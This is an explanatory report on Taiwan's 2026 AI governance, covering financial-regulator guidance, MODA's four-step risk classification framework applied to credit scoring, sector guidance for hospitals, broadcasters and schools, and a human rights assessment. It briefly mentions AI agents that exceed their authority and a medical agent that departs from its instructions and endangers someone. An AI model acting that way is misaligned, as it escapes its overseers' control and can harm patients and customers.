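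In their February 2026 answers, the insurance associations acknowledge that explaining a generative model directly is technically difficult. An insurer may instead explain the whole system by documenting each of the four stages of its life cycle. These records would help an auditor judge whether the insurer chose suitable data and tested the system properly, but a customer might still not learn why the system rejected a claim.

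Proportionality works well for low-risk tools, where a general description is enough. It is less convincing when a firm wants to use an opaque model for an important decision, because extra human oversight does not help much if the person in charge cannot understand the result. For credit scoring, a simpler model seems safer, even if it is slightly less accurate.

### AI attacks and AI agents

On 13 July 2026 the FSC issued guidance on the danger that criminals would use AI to attack financial firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Financial Supervisory Commission issued guidance on challenges and recommendations for financial industry* (2026). The next day it warned that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had revealed in April, could find security flaws quickly and leave firms much less time to fix them, as the Central News Agency's *Anthropic新模型掀資安挑戰 金管會籲金融業強化防禦*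 (2026) reported. The FSC urged firms to decide which flaws to repair first and to consider using AI in their own defence.

On 3 November, Bank SinoPac suffered 427 abnormal transfers worth more than NT$40 million, according to PinNews's *華南銀行傳盜轉爭議之際 金管會資安長會議籲金融業優先落實六大防護* (2026). The FSC said hackers had exploited a system supplier's security settings, and the bank returned the money to its customers. The article does not attribute the theft to AI, but the incident shows why the advice on suppliers matters.

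On 12 November the FSC met the security chiefs of banks, insurers and securities firms and set out six priorities, including fixing serious flaws, blocking suspicious transactions immediately and giving boards more responsibility for security and AI risks. The FSC also asked firms to assess whether to adopt defensive AI where they could control the risks. It wanted them to use such AI first to find and repair flaws, according to DIGITIMES's *金融業頻遭AI攻擊 金管會籲「以AI對抗AI」* (2026).

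Later that month the FSC required every financial institution to assess itself against 14 security measures by the end of 2026 and report the results to its next board meeting, as Ho Ying-chen (何映辰, 2026) reported in *金管會祭金融資安強化措施 限期年底完成自評提報董事會*. A firm that cannot carry out a measure may use an equally effective alternative, but it must record its reasons, analyse the risk and set a date for improvement. The firm's security chief must approve the alternative, and the firm must take major risks to the board. These requirements are much firmer than the 2024 guidelines, which set no deadlines and let firms decide what to report to their directors.

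The FSC does not appear to have revised the guidelines since the AI Basic Act took effect, and the insurers' answers of 2 February still rely on the 2024 text. The FSC has been adding separate documents. It said in *金融資安韌性發展藍圖* (2025), its plan to strengthen cybersecurity in finance, that it would write guidance on protecting AI systems. It has also prepared a consultation document on the safe use of AI agents, which it discussed with the security chiefs at the November meeting.

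AI agents could make the FSC's 2024 advice on human oversight harder to follow, as they do with the guidelines for civil servants. Chang Hsu-hung (張旭宏, 2026) reported in *逾200位金融高層齊聚2026臺灣週 聚焦資安韌性與AI* that Lin Yu-tai (林裕泰), head of the FSC's information department, told financial executives on 4 November to think of agents as "non-human employees". On that view, a bank would have to decide which accounts an agent may open and which payments it may make, as it does for a new employee.

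## How are other ministries writing AI guidance under the new risk framework?

The health, broadcasting and education authorities issued their current AI guidance between February and June 2026, before MODA published the new framework on 7 July. No ministry appears to have announced a risk-based rule under the framework, or declared any use of AI high-risk, between August and early December. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the framework among Taiwan's AI rules but lists no sector rule made under it.

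The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) sent a draft to the cabinet in March, according to its English summary, *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*. Minutes of a management meeting show that the ministry had hoped for approval by the end of May (*第24次主管會議紀錄*, 2026).

The framework covers only civilian AI. It does not directly bind private users of AI, as Tseng and Cheng (2026) explain in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. Tseng writes in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that later rules based on the framework will bind private users. MODA also expects ministries to turn the framework into legally binding rules, though they will need statutory powers to do so.

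### The four steps

Under MODA's framework, a ministry first lists how its sector uses AI or plans to use it. For each use, the ministry records the purpose, the technology and the people affected, from developers to third parties. It then repeats the remaining steps for each use, so the FSC would assess credit scoring and customer-service chatbots separately.

Next, the ministry checks the use against 20 subtypes of risk, in three groups:

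- eight technical flaws in the system itself, such as security holes, opaque decisions, bias and false information
- six problems in how people use AI or how it behaves after launch, such as over-reliance, deepfake fraud and agents that exceed their authority
- six effects on society and the environment, such as job losses, concentrated power and information warfare

MODA will review the list regularly, and ministries should watch for risks that it omits.

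The third step is to assess severity. If a use could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, the ministry must classify it as a high-risk AI application, even if no harm has occurred. The ministry should also consider whether disadvantaged people would suffer more from the same error. It can answer "yes", "no" or "hard to tell" on the form. If it chooses "hard to tell", it must monitor the use and assess it again at the next inventory.

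When a ministry judges severity, it must ignore existing laws, administrative measures and technical protections. The health ministry, for example, would have to assess diagnostic software as though no rule required a doctor to check the result. This prevents a ministry from dismissing a danger by pointing to safeguards that may not work. But it could also lead ministries to rate many well-controlled uses as severe, since a lot of medical and financial AI could do serious harm without safeguards.

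The ministry takes safeguards into account only in the fourth step, when it plans its response. It rates existing measures as sufficient, partial, inadequate or absent, and considers new ones where there are gaps. It must also weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI, including missed opportunities and weaker services. For example, if the health ministry wanted to restrict diagnostic software, it might have to consider patients who would wait longer for a diagnosis.

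MODA discusses the benefits lost by restricting an AI use in its guidance on responding to risk, but its severity test doesn't mention them. Those benefits should therefore affect how strictly a ministry regulates the use, but not whether the use is high-risk. MODA gives no method for comparing the lost benefits with the possible harm, so two ministries could reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

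A ministry can choose from a wide range of responses:

| Response | What a ministry could do |
|---|---|
| Encouragement | Help an industry write its own code; favour firms that follow one in government purchasing; offer checklists and advice to small firms |
| Transparency | Ask firms for documents they can back up; require them to label AI interactions or deepfakes |
| Checks before launch | Require approval, an impact assessment, an outside audit or records of how the system runs |
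| Restriction or ban | Use an existing or new law to limit a use that threatens harms listed in the AI Basic Act, if current technology cannot control the risk |

Ministries can combine these measures and don't have to try the mildest first. A high-risk finding creates duties for the ministry, but it does not automatically lead to prior approval or a ban. The ministry must require the firms it regulates to display clear cautions or warnings, a task the Act itself does not assign to anyone. It must also decide who is liable and under what conditions, and set up remedies, compensation or insurance.

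### Credit scoring in four steps

The FSC does not appear to have announced a finding on credit scoring. If it followed MODA's examples to reach one, it would first describe how banks use scoring models and who is involved, including bank staff, outside suppliers and applicants.

Several subtypes of risk apply. The bank may be unable to explain why it refused a loan, the model may treat some groups unfairly, and the data may expose applicants' private information. Loan officers might also accept the scores without checking them.

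To judge severity, the FSC can consult MODA's table of examples. Its examples of serious harm to property include refusing credit with no explanation and no way to appeal, and excluding particular groups from basic financial services. These examples are hypothetical and the FSC must still make its own judgement, but they point towards a high-risk finding.

The example of a credit refusal doesn't fit well with the rule on safeguards. An appeals process is a safeguard, so the FSC should ignore it when judging severity, but the harm in the example arises because there is no appeal. Read literally, the example might make credit scoring high-risk only at banks without an appeals process. It makes more sense to treat credit scoring as high-risk across the sector and consider appeals later, because ministries classify uses of AI under the framework, rather than individual firms.

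In the last step, the FSC would review applicants' existing protections. In its 2024 guidelines, it advises banks to explain decisions and hear complaints, and data protection law covers applicants' records. Because banks don't have to follow this advice, the FSC might reasonably rate the protection as partial. It could encourage the Bankers Association to require its members to explain decisions, or issue a regulation itself if banking law gives it the authority.

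Prior approval for every credit model would be harder to justify because it could delay improvements that help applicants. The FSC would still have to deal with warnings, liability and remedies after a high-risk finding, whatever approach it chose.

### Why a bank and the FSC could reach different results

Under the FSC's guidelines, a bank judges the risk of its own system and takes its remedies into account, while MODA's framework has the FSC judge a use across the whole sector and ignore remedies at first. A bank with careful loan officers and a good appeals process could therefore rate its credit model moderate-risk even if the FSC found credit scoring high-risk, and neither would necessarily be wrong.

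Conversely, a bank might give a complex internal system a high risk rating because its operations depend on it, while the FSC might find that a failure would do little harm to anyone outside the bank. The bank's rating guides its own controls but does not determine whether the FSC must require warnings or arrange compensation.

MODA used another method in its March 2024 draft guidelines on testing AI products, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*. The draft is voluntary and covers the information, telecommunications, communications, cybersecurity and internet industries. It takes four risk levels from the European Union's draft AI Act and classifies credit scoring as high-risk. It also suggests that firms estimate risk by multiplying impact by likelihood, whereas the only test in the 2026 framework is whether serious harm is possible.

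The draft lists ten qualities to test: safety, explainability, resilience, fairness, accuracy, transparency, accountability, reliability, privacy and security. But it describes tests for only five of them, and the first version of its automated tool works only with large language models, the kind behind chatbots. To test fairness, an evaluator changes a detail in a question, such as a person's age or sex, and checks whether the answer stays the same. A bank could test a credit model the same way, but it would need a different tool.

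The government's AI evaluation centre published new results for openly available language models on 1 May 2026, according to MODA's minutes. It tested them on Taiwanese values and on questions from university entrance exams in Chinese and social studies. One Taiwanese company, APMIC, agreed to have its results published. The scores may help an agency choose a chatbot that understands Taiwan, but they are of little use for judging whether a system would treat loan applicants fairly.

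### Guidance for hospitals, broadcasters and schools

The education ministry approved version 2.1 of its advice to schools on using generative AI, *中小學使用「生成式人工智慧」注意事項2.1*, on 11 February 2026. Earlier versions date from July 2024 and December 2025. The health ministry issued its guidelines for medical institutions using generative AI, *醫療機構應用生成式人工智慧指引*, on 29 May. The National Communications Commission (NCC), which regulates broadcasting, published its guidance on 10 June, as Chao and Shih (2026) reported in *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content*.

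| Authority | Addressees | Main demands | Stated force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Public and private hospitals and clinics | Assess generative AI before using it, test it, monitor it and keep people responsible for decisions | Administrative guidance, not mandatory |
| NCC | Broadcast media | Disclose AI-generated news content, credit outside sources and verify content | Administrative guidance, as a reference for self-regulation |
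| Education ministry | Teachers, administrators and parents in primary and secondary education | Check AI output, protect pupils' data and prefer tools designed for education | Advice for reference |

The health ministry's guidelines are the most detailed. Three of their nine points apply before a hospital adopts a system, two during its introduction and four during its later use. The guidelines cover tasks such as drafting medical records, supporting clinical decisions and communicating with patients.

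A hospital that wants to use generative AI to draft medical records should first put a person or unit with expertise in care quality and clinical safety in charge of assessing the system. That person or unit would grade the system by its reliability and possible effect on patients' care. The hospital should also assess the system's security and check that it complies with data protection and medical law.

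If the hospital rates the system as high-risk, it should test the system in isolation before trying it in a few departments. It should decide in advance what results would justify expanding or pausing the trial. Its contract should require the supplier to disclose which language model and version the system uses. The hospital also needs a way to return to an earlier version or to manual work if something goes wrong.

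Once the system is running, medical staff must review and sign the records. The hospital should track errors and how often staff correct the drafts, since frequent corrections could be a sign of a problem. If the system records consultations, staff should tell patients why beforehand and stop recording if a patient clearly refuses. A chatbot that the public uses directly should carry a notice that it is AI and may be wrong.

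The guidelines are not mandatory, so a hospital may choose other measures. It must still obey existing laws on medical records, privacy and professional practice. Software mainly for diagnosis or treatment may be a medical device, subject to device law.

A hospital's high-risk rating leads to staged testing, but it does not count as a high-risk finding by the health ministry under MODA's framework. To make that finding, the health ministry would have to judge clinical uses across the sector. MODA's examples of serious harm include a mistaken AI-assisted diagnosis for which responsibility is unclear. In its guidelines, the health ministry tells hospitals to divide responsibilities with suppliers by contract, but the guidelines do not set up compensation or insurance for injured patients. A high-risk finding would require the ministry to address compensation or insurance.

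The guidelines also leave out AI agents because, according to the ministry, they are not yet common in medical care and raise unresolved questions of safety and liability. However, one of the examples of serious harm in MODA's framework is a medical agent that departs from its instructions and endangers someone. If hospitals plan to adopt agents, the ministry will have to consider them in its inventory.

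The NCC's advice on broadcasting is narrower but easier to check. Viewers could notice if a channel ignored it, while a patient would find it much harder to tell whether a hospital had assessed its software properly. A news programme that uses AI-generated content should disclose this prominently throughout. For disasters and similar events, the NCC advises broadcasters to use animations, illustrations or sketches instead of highly realistic AI images.

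The education ministry's guidance covers everyday decisions in schools, such as what to do when a teacher suspects that a pupil used AI to write an essay. The school can use a detection tool only as a first check, because a false result could lead it to punish an honest pupil. It should also look at the essay and how the pupil produced it, use the teacher's judgement, and explain the evidence and procedure to the pupil and parents.

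Teachers may not use personal accounts to process pupils' data in AI tools. The ministry prefers educational tools or versions that the school has approved, and wants schools to obtain parents' informed consent. If a pupil is the victim of a sexual deepfake, adults should help save screenshots as evidence, avoid forwarding the images and report them to the authorities. Although the ministry offers all this as a reference, it often uses the firm wording "may not". It also tells schools to write clear rules on AI in homework, and these could affect pupils more directly than the national advice.

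All three authorities finished their documents too early to follow version 1.0 of the framework. The health ministry and the NCC linked theirs to the AI Basic Act, and the education ministry cited the Act in support of tools designed for education. The rest of the health ministry's document draws on foreign and international sources, including guidance from Britain's health service and Japan's health ministry. The document lists six sources of risk instead of MODA's 20 subtypes and leaves hospitals to grade their own systems.

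It is unclear whether any of the three authorities has revised its document since July. The health ministry has promised to update its document when necessary. MODA tells ministries to review their rules regularly but sets no date for bringing older guidance into line with the framework.

### The human rights assessment and its critics

MODA's human rights assessment offers some evidence about which uses ministries should examine first. Experts and government bodies rated the likelihood and impact of 18 situations on a scale of 1 to 5. MODA received 38 valid questionnaires and multiplied the two ratings to give each situation a score of up to 25.

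AI-assisted cyberattacks ranked first at 19.11, followed by illegal or harmful content at 18.96 and deepfakes at 18.60. The Central News Agency reported that deepfakes also ranked in the top three in the separate assessments on children and gender. Important decisions without human review or a way to appeal ranked sixth at 17.16. The respondents were thinking of decisions on welfare, credit scores and account suspensions.

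Decisions that AI cannot explain, including loan approvals, ranked only eleventh, with a score of 15.53. Respondents thought they were very likely but gave them the second-lowest rating for impact. MODA's framework nevertheless uses an unexplained credit refusal as an example of serious harm. The two assessments are compatible, because the applicant in the framework's example also cannot appeal, and a refusal could seriously harm one applicant even if experts rated the general problem as less damaging than deepfakes.

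Some experts doubted that human review would always help. They pointed to a Dutch childcare benefits algorithm and to AI welfare checks in Denmark, where biased systems could disadvantage groups such as migrant or low-income families. An official may formally make the final decision but simply accept whatever the algorithm flagged. For credit scoring, the FSC would therefore need to check whether loan officers change decisions, not just whether a bank employs them.

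The ranking is weak evidence for setting priorities. Every situation scored between 13.39 and 19.11, and the scores reflect the opinions of a small group at one time. MODA acknowledged it had little time and could not gather enough first-hand views from the people most affected. It also warned readers not to infer policy priorities from the scores alone.

The National Human Rights Commission, part of the government's watchdog branch, urged the government in December 2025 to assess how its own high-risk AI affects human rights. The commission's non-binding recommendations, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書*, also call for affected people and civil society groups to take part in the assessments, and for the government to repeat them if necessary.

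The commission also objected that the AI Basic Act has no mechanism to check whether the government carries out its rules on risk, liability and compensation. It wrote this before MODA completed either the framework or the human rights assessment, and neither seems to have attracted much direct criticism since. But the objection still applies to the framework, because ministries fill in their own forms, with no deadline and no duty to publish them. If a ministry has announced no high-risk uses, the public cannot tell whether it found none or has not yet checked.
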